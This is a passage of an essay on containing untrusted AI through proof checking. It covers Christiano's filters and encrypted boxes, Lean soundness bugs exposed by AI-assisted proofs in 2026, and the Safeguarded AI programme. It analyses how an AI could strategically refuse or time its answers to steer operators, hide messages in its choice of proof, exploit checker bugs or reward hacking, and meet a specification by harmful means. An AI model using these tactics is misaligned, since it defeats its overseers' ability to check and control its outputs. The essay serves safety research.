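Where the method is feasible, it can produce designs as well as proofs. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* lists as possible outputs software and hardware built to a specification, flaws in existing software, and ways to break ciphers. It rates these as clearly possible but probably not enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI. Designs for molecular machines would be enough, but it is unclear whether anyone could specify them mathematically. They would also depend on a model of chemistry, so the problem of transfer would return.

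Requiring a unique answer prevents the AI from picking a harmful design out of many good ones, but it doesn't help if most designs that meet the specification are harmful. Christiano mentioned the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. In that case the alphabetically first cure probably would too, even if nobody chose it with bad intentions.

### Refusing and stalling

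The AI can always fail to answer, and its operators can't forbid this, because some problems will be too hard for it. An AI that foresees what people will do next can use its failures to guide them. If they plan to ask for a cautious design first and a riskier one if that fails, an AI that prefers the riskier design only has to fail the first request. Each additional theorem that the AI is asked to prove, and can prove, doubles its options. With 20 such theorems, it can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of success and failure.

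*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests two partial remedies. People could run different AIs on problems of different difficulty, and modify or stop using any AI that fails at a problem it should have solved. This depends on how well people can judge difficulty, which is hard for unsolved problems. They could also decide in advance which question to ask after each possible result, so that they can examine every branch of the plan before the AI has any influence over it. But writing such a plan for making the world safe would require people to do much of the thinking they wanted help with.

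Timing is easier to deal with. If the AI could answer at any second within ten minutes, it would have 600 moments to choose from, and its choice could carry about 9 bits on top of the official one. Christiano's filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports when the ten minutes are up. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* adopts nearly the same rule and treats a late answer as a refusal.

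Christiano also tried to remove the motive for refusing. He imagined each AI as a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy humanity, but wants even more to be released into another world rather than destroyed. People summon a new genie for every question. They release it if its proof passes the filter and destroy it otherwise, so a genie that can find a proof never gains by hiding it. In practice, the genie would be an AI that cares only whether someone presses a reward button before a punishment button.

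In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without contact by predicting one another. A reader called jimrandomh replied that under Christiano's assumptions the genies have nothing to trade, since a genie that sacrifices itself gets a bad outcome that the others can't make up for. But he thought the assumptions were unlikely to hold, since a genie that took over the world might, for example, find a way to undo its punishment.

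Christiano eventually added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". He had found he couldn't prove even simple statements about what a rational AI would do. For instance, an AI that wants the reward button pressed might hold back because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that whether the real button gets pressed depends on its restraint. Wei Dai, who had also pointed out problems with Cohen's theorem, suggested that the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which one would lose by doing so.

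A more basic weakness of the scheme is that it depends on what the AI wants. Checking the output was attractive because it made the AI's wants irrelevant. When Yudkowsky made a similar complaint, Christiano replied that a desire for a button press is far easier to specify than human values. That is surely true, but people would still have to get a superintelligent AI to keep that desire. Alice's original machine is much less exposed to these problems. If people ask about one theorem and the AI refuses, they are no worse off than before, as long as they don't take the 0 to mean that the theorem is false.

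### Christiano's encrypted box

A filter on the AI's answers does not block heat or radio waves, which worried Bob when the computer was on the Moon. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) had proposed dealing with them through homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program in encrypted form while revealing nothing about it except its length. People encrypt a dangerous AI, give it whatever data it needs, and ask it for the code of a friendly one. They then destroy the dangerous AI, and a checker, also running in encrypted form, tests whether the code is certifiably friendly. People decrypt only the checker's yes-or-no answer, a single bit. If the answer is yes, they run the friendly AI, still encrypted, and decrypt only its output.

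The argument for its safety assumes that the encryption is secure. If running the encrypted AI had a detectable effect that running an encrypted harmless program did not, people could use that effect to tell the two programs apart, which would break the encryption. The guarantee holds only if the AI cannot access the secret key, and Christiano warned that computations using the key could leak it through radiation.

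Homomorphic encryption is also extremely slow. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes splitting the program among three computers instead, so that the data on any one of them look random. In a demonstration with a large pattern in Conway's Game of Life, this took about three times as long as an ordinary run. The computers would have to be far apart, because researchers have found hidden signals between isolated machines at distances of up to 87.5 metres. The post recommends at least a kilometre, which would slow the messages the computers must constantly exchange.

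The main objection to Christiano's plan concerns the certificate, which nobody has. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people who couldn't build a friendly AI themselves would ever be able to verify the friendliness of one designed by a hostile superintelligence. The proofs the commenter had in mind would ensure that an AI kept its programmers' good intentions as it modified itself, but could not establish that a finished AI from an untrusted source had good intentions. Christiano answered that the superintelligence could write the proof, so people would need only a formal language for stating what friendliness is. He admitted that this might be as hard as the original problem. Until someone develops such a language, the box can still be used, as he suggested in a later edit to the post, for problems with a single answer that a program can check.

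## AI proofs and the Lean proof checker in 2026

A machine that may output only checked proofs is no more trustworthy than its proof checker. In 2026 two AI-assisted proofs tested Lean, the checker that Yudkowsky's Alice might well choose today. Lean accepted an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July and a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

### What Lean trusts

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematics, usually using Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in other languages, and a proof as an object of that type. For instance, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking types, much as an ordinary compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that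 expects a number.

The kernel, a small core of code, does this checking. The rest of Lean only helps people or AIs build the object. A mistake there should do no harm, because the kernel will reject a badly built object. The official kernel is a C++ program. Lean's slides from June 2026 list several independent versions, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself.

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof also trusts its axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The three standard axioms are, roughly, that equivalent statements are equal, that mathematicians may treat related objects as one object, and that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection. A dishonest prover could add the Riemann hypothesis as a fourth axiom and then prove it in one line. An unfinished proof can also contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap for now. Lean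 can list the axioms a theorem uses, which reveals both problems.

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In Mathlib, division has to give a result for every pair of numbers, so dividing by zero is defined to give zero. Someone who asks for a number x with 1/x = 0, expecting that none exists, will get the unintended solution x = 0, with a valid proof.

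The Riemann hypothesis needs similar care. It concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathlib's version says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The usual statement doesn't need the condition s ≠ 1, because ζ has no value at s = 1. Mathlib has to assign it a value there, so the condition makes clear that the hypothesis doesn't depend on that arbitrary value.

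Finally, people trust the computer that does the checking. In *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein warned that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code in a proof's files can spoil the verification or destroy files. The kernel examines the proof that those files build, but compiling the files runs the code in them.

### The false disproof of July 2026

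The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean and nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, which should have no proof. Since anything follows from a falsehood, the same trick could have proved any statement, including the Collatz conjecture itself. Gopinathan reported the bug, Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, and a corrected version came out the same day. These details come from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who started the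 Lean project in 2013. The forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes much of it.

The kernel had failed to check the types of some arguments in an unusual kind of definition. De Moura stressed that this was a mistake in the program and that Lean's logic was sound. A logic is a specified world, and here the program did not match the specification.

nanoda did check those arguments, but a version from the previous week had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name elsewhere. In the place that the official kernel never inspected, the false proof had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came a week before the report of the Lean bug, so anyone using both programs with an up-to-date nanoda would have caught the false proof. lean4lean would not have helped, because its code for these definitions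 was a port of the official kernel's. The bug also defeated comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 therefore advised people who check such proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only recently become available. Other events that summer fit his suggestion. According to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026, Patrick Hulin had just found another soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This bug was less serious because only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat.

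The July bugs led to a broader clean-up. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth possible one. Two of the five could get past comparator unless people also ran an outside checker such as nanoda. In September the security company Trail of Bits made Lean display blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the cause to a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings. The company's researchers found the flaw while testing GPT-5.6 for code review.

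Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the false disproof, points out that many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs. In ordinary use, checking worked fairly well because people were suspicious of a sudden answer to a famous question and had the whole file to examine.

The one-bit provability oracle would have had neither advantage. In late July 2026 it could have output a 1 for a false theorem and left people nothing to examine. If the theorem had been obscure, people might have relied on it for years. Hiding the proof protects readers from messages in it but also prevents them from rechecking it with a better program.

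### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started working in earnest on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 6 October 2026. After trying several approaches, they made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining existing methods. By the next day they had also proved a generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He did not write an ordinary paper, and the proof is far too long for a person to check, so its acceptance depended on Lean from the start.

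The Lean and Mathlib communities announced a day later that they had full confidence in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a detailed public record of the checks.

One danger was that the files might prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement in a journal the year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. But a library somewhere in the 17 million lines could define an easier statement under the same name. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that imported only Mathlib and stated the hypothesis. Two independent tools, comparator and a function of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Sutherland's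 record shows that all five main theorems matched their intended statements. He also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, a sensible precaution against a subtle error in its wording.

Dozens of people independently compiled the library without errors, and all got the same raw proof file. They could do this because a Lean project records exactly which versions of Lean and its libraries it uses, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof had no gaps marked "sorry" and no extra assumptions.

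Several programs then checked the raw file. nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three minutes. lean4lean checked all 175,187 modules. Five initially hit a limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The joint statement says that the official kernel also checked the raw file. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that check was still in progress on 22 November. By then he had put every module through the kernel separately, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

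The raw file is an export that lists definitions and proof steps and contains no programs to run. This deals with Bernstein's warning as far as the result is concerned. Malicious code in the source files might have tampered with Lean during compilation, or even with the export, but the export would still have needed a valid proof of the right statement to pass the checkers, which ran where that code could not reach them.

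con-leche and another checker, con-ron, differ from the rest in an important way. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory itself is sound. The idea of verifying a checker is older. *Lean4Lean* describes three ways to guard against mistakes in a proof assistant, which are testing it, writing it again independently and formally verifying it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that testing helps least with soundness bugs, because they are rare. lean4lean is itself a step towards a verified checker, and work on it had already exposed one soundness bug in Lean. It then turned out to share the Collatz bug, so a plan to verify a program is clearly no substitute for having done it.

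### Random errors and deliberate search

The usual argument for running several checkers, given in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about honest mistakes. If three checkers each accept one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, a proof that a mathematician got wrong by mistake will get past all three only once in a billion cases.

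A prover that keeps trying has much better odds. If it can generate a billion flawed proofs and test them on its own copies of the checkers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. A capable AI wouldn't need to try them at random either. It could read the checkers' code, find a bug in each and build a single proof that exploits them all. Write B₁, B₂ and B₃ for the sets of false proofs that the three checkers accept. Against random error, what matters is how rarely a flawed proof falls into all three sets. Against a perfect search, it matters only whether

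B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ B₃

contains anything at all.

The false Collatz disproof belonged to such an intersection. It relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and a random mistake would hardly ever have triggered both. But if one checker skips part of a proof, that part can contain anything, including whatever triggers a bug in the other checker. Not every pair of bugs can be combined this way. The official kernel would have rejected the proof if it had checked the expression that triggered nanoda's bug. So each extra checker still makes it harder to find a false proof that all of them accept, especially if the extra checker was written from scratch.

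People can also choose a checker after the AI has handed over its proof, an advantage that the calculation leaves out. The file can't change by then, and the checker can be one that the AI has never seen or that nobody had written at the time. Checking 17 million lines takes half an hour or less. Any programmer who distrusts the existing checkers can still write another and try it on the Riemann proof. Such checks would soon expose the false disproof, since corrected versions of the programs that accepted it already reject it.

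One verified checker would protect better against a dishonest superintelligence than a dozen ordinary ones. If con-leche's correctness proof holds, con-leche accepts no false proofs, so no false proof can pass every checker in a group that includes it, however hard the AI searches for one. But somebody has to check the correctness proof too, and a proof about a program does not cover the chips that run it.

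No evidence suggests that Claude tried to deceive anyone about the Riemann hypothesis. The concern is more about how developers train such systems. Developers who reward an AI whenever Lean accepts its proof have given it a goal about a real program, and the AI can meet that goal by exploiting a soundness bug as well as by writing a correct proof. It would probably write a correct proof where that is easier. But if a statement is false or extremely hard to prove, exploiting the bug may be the only way to get the reward.

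### Claude was not in a box

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a severe test of proof checking but not of containment. Claude was trained on human writing and knew a great deal about the world. Alpöge talked with it for weeks, read its ideas and steered it towards promising ones. Mint (2026) quotes his remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* allows people to study an AI's work only because the AI would have no reason to influence them, and nobody had established that Claude had no such reason.

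The checks put volunteers' computers at considerable risk. To obtain the inert export, people first had to compile the library, which meant running millions of lines of largely AI-written code on their own computers. The export protected the result of the check, but not the computers that produced the export. If the code had contained an attack, dozens of volunteers would have run it within about a day. Anyone who wanted to use Lean while confining an AI would have to make the AI write the raw proof directly, or discard the computer that compiled the AI's code.

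The order of the steps in a proof of this size could also hide a message thousands of words long. Mathematicians now want to read the proof, or at least a simplified version, for its ideas. The filters that Christiano proposed for an untrusted AI would have kept the proof from them unless the AI had no choice about which proof to send.

### True but harmful results

A proof checker tests whether a theorem follows from the axioms, but a correct theorem can still be dangerous to know. Most encryption relies on some calculation taking an attacker too long. If an AI proved that a certain short program recovers the key to a widely used cipher within an hour, any checker that works correctly would accept the proof.

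In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Each company had made its discoveries independently of the other. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and are not programming errors, so they had been there all along. The two companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Both descriptions may be right if an attack would take time to develop but organisations will take years to replace the affected systems.

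The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also brought forward their own move to the new standards to the first half of 2027. These were human decisions about who should know a result and what to do about it, in which a proof checker has no part. People also disagreed about whether the research should continue. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They replied, in effect, that stopping would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

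A checker could make a harmful result more useful to an attacker by confirming that it works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two milder attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up like the one against AES is much harder to confirm. Lean proofs can help there, though experts still have to check that the theorem states the intended claim.

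Limiting the output to one bit would reduce the danger but not remove it. Suppose people ask whether any program of under a million bits breaks a given cipher within an hour, and the answer is yes. They don't get the program, but if the answer becomes public, every attacker learns that the search is worth the money. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their exact discovery timelines secret, perhaps because a rival could infer even from dates how hard a problem is. It may be safest not to ask such a question until the people who depend on the cipher can replace it.

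### Was the oracle useless?

Alice gave settling the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what a provability oracle could do, and Bob replied that the machine would be useless. Alice turned out to be right about the mathematics. In 2026 an AI helped to prove the hypothesis, and within a day people who did not understand the proof established that it was correct, without having to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

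Even the single bit would have been valuable in this case. Number theorists have long proved theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a trustworthy 1 would have removed the "if" from all of them. The generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, if true, would also guarantee that a simple test for whether n is prime always gives the right answer, as long as it tries every base up to 2(ln n)². The practical gain is small here because other reliable tests exist, but many results in pure mathematics had no such substitute.

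Mathematicians still want much more than a yes-or-no answer. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands the proof yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Early reviewers say that one of its core ideas is to carry over methods from the Weil conjectures, which are theorems about equations in finite number systems. An idea like that may matter more than the theorem itself. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft explanation for other mathematicians.

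Bob's test was whether the machine could end the danger from other people's AIs, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't reduce that danger. His side also relied on Yudkowsky's observation that safety researchers seldom know which theorem they want. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, since Riemann had posed the question in 1859 and the formal version was ready before Alpöge and Claude began. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what would make a powerful AI safe, and without one, even a better prover can't prove that an AI is safe.

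An AI might help people find the statement, though. Alpöge credits Claude with important ideas for combining existing methods into a new proof, which suggests Claude can do some of the thinking that Yudkowsky said took up most of his colleagues' time. But those ideas came up in open conversation with a mathematician, and a one-bit oracle could not have conveyed them.

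## Safeguarded AI: plans verified against a model of the real world

Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, set out to extend proof checking from theorems to plans for the real world. The effects of a plan for running a power grid, for example, depend on facts about the world, so people first build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and define what counts as harm in it. An AI can then try to prove that the plan is safe according to the model, and a program can check the proof. The AI need not be trustworthy, because nobody acts on its plan until the proof passes.

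### From a forum post to a national programme

The idea goes back to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a forum post of December 2022 by David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. He proposed separating jobs that a single trained network would otherwise do together: modelling the world and what people want from it, planning, and acting. He wanted a system capable enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI.

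The proposal depends on several hypotheses. One is that people can train a sufficiently accurate model of the world and still understand it as well as they understand existing science. Another is that they can find a list of features such that keeping every one near zero makes a catastrophe very unlikely. A third is that software can prove tight enough limits on what a plan will do. davidad thought that if any of these were false, people would notice before using the system, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right about the proofs, since people wouldn't use a plan without one. It is less convincing about the model, because a proof can be valid even when the model is wrong, and so wouldn't reveal the error.

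The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in a programme whose web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described the general method. A world model predicts what an AI's output would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes how far the output meets the specification according to the model.

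In a fully specified world such as chess, the rule T gives a single forecast for each state and action. The world model may instead return many probability distributions:

m(s, a) = {P₁, P₂, P₃, …}

It does so because modellers are ignorant in two ways. They may know from long records how often a gas plant breaks down, and can give that a probability. But they may know only the lowest and highest number of people who will put the kettle on at half-time. The model should then allow everything in that range without assigning odds. To certify a plan, the verifier must show that

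P(harm | plan) ≤ 0.001

for every forecast P that the model allows, or use whatever other limit the specification sets.

### One plan, from proposal to acceptance

ARIA originally hoped to demonstrate the method on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. Suppose a town will use between 90 and 110 megawatts from six to seven this evening. A wind farm will supply between 20 and 40, a gas plant 60, and a battery up to 30. The gas plant has at most a 0.04 per cent chance of failing during the hour, and the battery at most 0.05 per cent. The specification counts a shortfall in supply as harm, and allows at most a 0.1 per cent chance of one.

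The AI first proposes to draw only 20 megawatts from the battery and sell the rest in the morning. With moderate wind and demand, the town would have 60 + 30 + 20 = 110 megawatts and need 100. But the model also allows weak wind and high demand together, which would leave the town with 100 megawatts when it needs 110. The plan therefore has no valid certificate, so the verifier rejects it.

Next the AI proposes disconnecting the eastern half of the town. Supply then easily covers the reduced demand, so the verifier accepts the plan. The verifier cannot catch this unintended solution because it meets the specification as written. People have to notice that the specification ignores customers who have been cut off. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more general definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a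 better outcome. For a household, the default is having electricity. They admit that applying this definition in a complex model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

With the specification corrected, the AI proposes drawing up to 30 megawatts from the battery. Its certificate has two steps:

1. If both machines work, supply is at least 60 + 20 + 30 = 110 megawatts, which covers the highest demand.
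2. The chance that either machine fails is at most 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 per cent, which is below the limit.

The verifier confirms both steps and the operator uses the plan. A monitor then compares the grid with the model. If a football match goes to penalties and demand climbs past 110, the model no longer describes the grid, so the monitor hands over to a simpler backup controller. The backup might switch off a factory whose owner has agreed to occasional cuts in return for cheaper power. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such a backup because simply shutting down the main controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

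A real grid has many more parts, and its certificate would be far longer. The AI would still do the difficult search, and people would be responsible for the model and the specification.

### A proof from an author nobody trusts

*Provably safe systems*, which the physicist Max Tegmark wrote with Steve Omohundro in 2023, argues that people can trust a proof whoever wrote it, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the verifier for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an AI write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, but never the proof checker.

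Their argument is sound, leaving aside bugs in the checker such as those found in Lean in 2026. The sum 60 + 20 + 30 comes to 110 even if the AI that wrote it wants the town to go dark. The AI could still hide a message in its choice among acceptable plans, as it could in its choice among proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, suggests the same remedy of demanding a unique answer or, where that is too difficult, limiting how much information the choice can carry.

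Tegmark and Omohundro also make a much stronger claim, that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. However, the theorem guarantees only that the axioms allow a violation, which may be impossible in reality. If the model let the town's demand reach 120 megawatts, no plan would pass, even if real demand never went above 105. People may also fail to find a proof that exists. It is more dangerous if the axioms leave out something that goes wrong in reality, because an unsafe plan may then have a proof of safety.

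### When the model is wrong

Errors in the model matter far more here than in Armstrong's sealed room. If the room's simulated chemistry is wrong, the AI's cure fails in a laboratory and people lose some time, but the grid operator acts on the AI's plan that evening. The model also has to include real power stations and customers, so the AI can learn a great deal about the outside world. Safeguarded AI therefore gives up whatever protection the AI's ignorance of that world might offer, and it does not require the AI to be indifferent to it. Its safety case depends on checking plans against the model, and that check can miss dangers if the model is wrong.

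A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a plan has a certificate that it is at most 0.1 per cent likely to cause harm if reality lies within the modelled set. People think there is a 95 per cent chance that it does. If they know nothing about what happens otherwise, they have to allow for certain harm in the remaining 5 per cent of cases:

P(harm) ≤ 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095

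The overall bound is about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times the figure on the certificate. Almost all of it comes from the model, so a stricter certificate would barely lower it.

| Chance that reality lies within the set | Certified limit on harm | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The true risk may be much lower, because a plan can turn out well even when the model is wrong. A monitor would lower the bound to about 0.6 per cent if it caught nine out of ten departures from the model in time for the backup to prevent all harm. But a monitor can only react to what its sensors measure, and some damage is irreversible by the time anyone can measure it.

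The bound holds whichever certified plan the AI picks, since it already counts every failure of the model as a disaster. But the 95 per cent is hard to justify, because it has to cover everything that any certified plan might do. Engineers might check the grid model against ten years of ordinary evenings and find it right on 95 per cent of them. That would be weak evidence that the model is right about an unusual plan, such as one that switches the battery on and off a thousand times an hour, and an AI searching for high scores is likely to find unusual plans.

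Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A plan proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1 per cent per hour, this comes to 97.6 per cent for a day but only about 49 per cent for a 30-day month. Operators can therefore certify short plans and renew them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version in which the verifier has to show only that the system will stay, for the next couple of steps, in a condition from which the backup controller can recover. It does not have to show that the main controller is safe indefinitely.

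Modellers can also make the set of models larger, so that it is more likely to contain reality. A commenter on davidad's 2022 post described the hope that if an AI slips something harmful into a plan, at least one model in a large enough set should reveal it, and the plan will fail. But every addition also makes it harder for good plans to pass. The town's equipment can supply only 110 megawatts in the worst case, so raising the highest demand in the set to 111 would rule out every plan. The approach needs sets large enough to contain reality and small enough to let useful plans pass, and much of the dispute about it is over whether such sets exist outside engineering.

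### People and viruses

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal proofs mostly do not carry over to the physical world. Proofs apply to symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain kinds of internal fault, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

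Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson wrote that scientists would have to simulate a whole body for years to predict precisely what a new virus does to someone. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. More generally, he objected that a proof about a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world.

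The defenders reply that a model can be vague and still be true. A statement that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct without giving the exact temperature. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that scientists need not simulate a body to show that a virus cannot infect people. They could model whether any of the virus's proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let the virus in. The test would err on the safe side, though it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

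This answers the demand for whole-body simulations well, although the post concedes that even the narrower calculation is beyond current abilities. The test also covers only one kind of harm. A bacterium can kill without entering a cell, and Dickson had already pointed out that somebody might insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA. Somebody has to think of each further kind of harm and devise a separate conservative test for it.

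People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They propose listing a range of possible behaviours and proving that the plan is safe for all of them. This works for the town's electricity because thousands of households average out, so nobody has to predict what each one will do. It would not work for a plan that includes a conversation with the energy minister, because one person might do so many different things after a persuasive conversation that nearly no plan could be proved safe for all of them. A commenter on the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

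The post largely concedes this. It says the approach suits domains that people understand well scientifically, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and is not promising for chatbots. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on the programme, also answered Dickson's complaint that its supporters promise a failure rate of zero, pointing out that the specification may set a limit on the probability of harm. With both clarifications, the proposal is much more plausible but covers much less, because many of the tasks people now use AI for consist mainly of language.

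Dalrymple and colleagues reply more ambitiously to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take control would itself have to predict the world reliably, so accurate enough models must be possible. But the AI's predictions may depend on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, while the verifier needs a model that people can inspect. The safety model also has to account for every harmful plan, since the AI needs only one to work.

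In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the two people who wrote *Provably safe systems* makes the more practical suggestion that engineers should design systems so that people can verify their safety. For example, a grid with a large battery and a factory that can be switched off is easier to reason about than one without them. This approach doesn't help with human bodies, which nobody designed, but it could help substantially with infrastructure.

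### What ARIA had built and dropped by late 2026

ARIA's programme moved towards the narrower version. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the method needed. davidad wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled this because AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He added the money to the budget for tools, such as languages for writing models and specifications and software for storing and checking proofs.

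ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. These projects were meant to show that people could use powerful AI through a "gatekeeper" that releases only verified results, as a safer alternative to an open chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann had by then succeeded davidad as director, and he stayed on as an adviser.

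These reasons concern the pace and politics of AI, so the change does not show that modelling a grid is infeasible, but it does postpone the test the programme's critics most wanted to see. Some first-round work on physical systems went ahead. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, and by December 2026 it was working with companies on possible uses. Ammann still lists controllers with monitors and backups among the intended applications, but ARIA's summary of the programme that month included no physical system already running on certified plans.

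The main application is now cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. One aim is to contain AI agents, and another is to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's terms for further applicants, teams state their assumptions about attackers, prove that their software is secure under those assumptions, and then let a separate team try to break it. This tests the model as well as the proof, because a successful break-in may reveal a false assumption.

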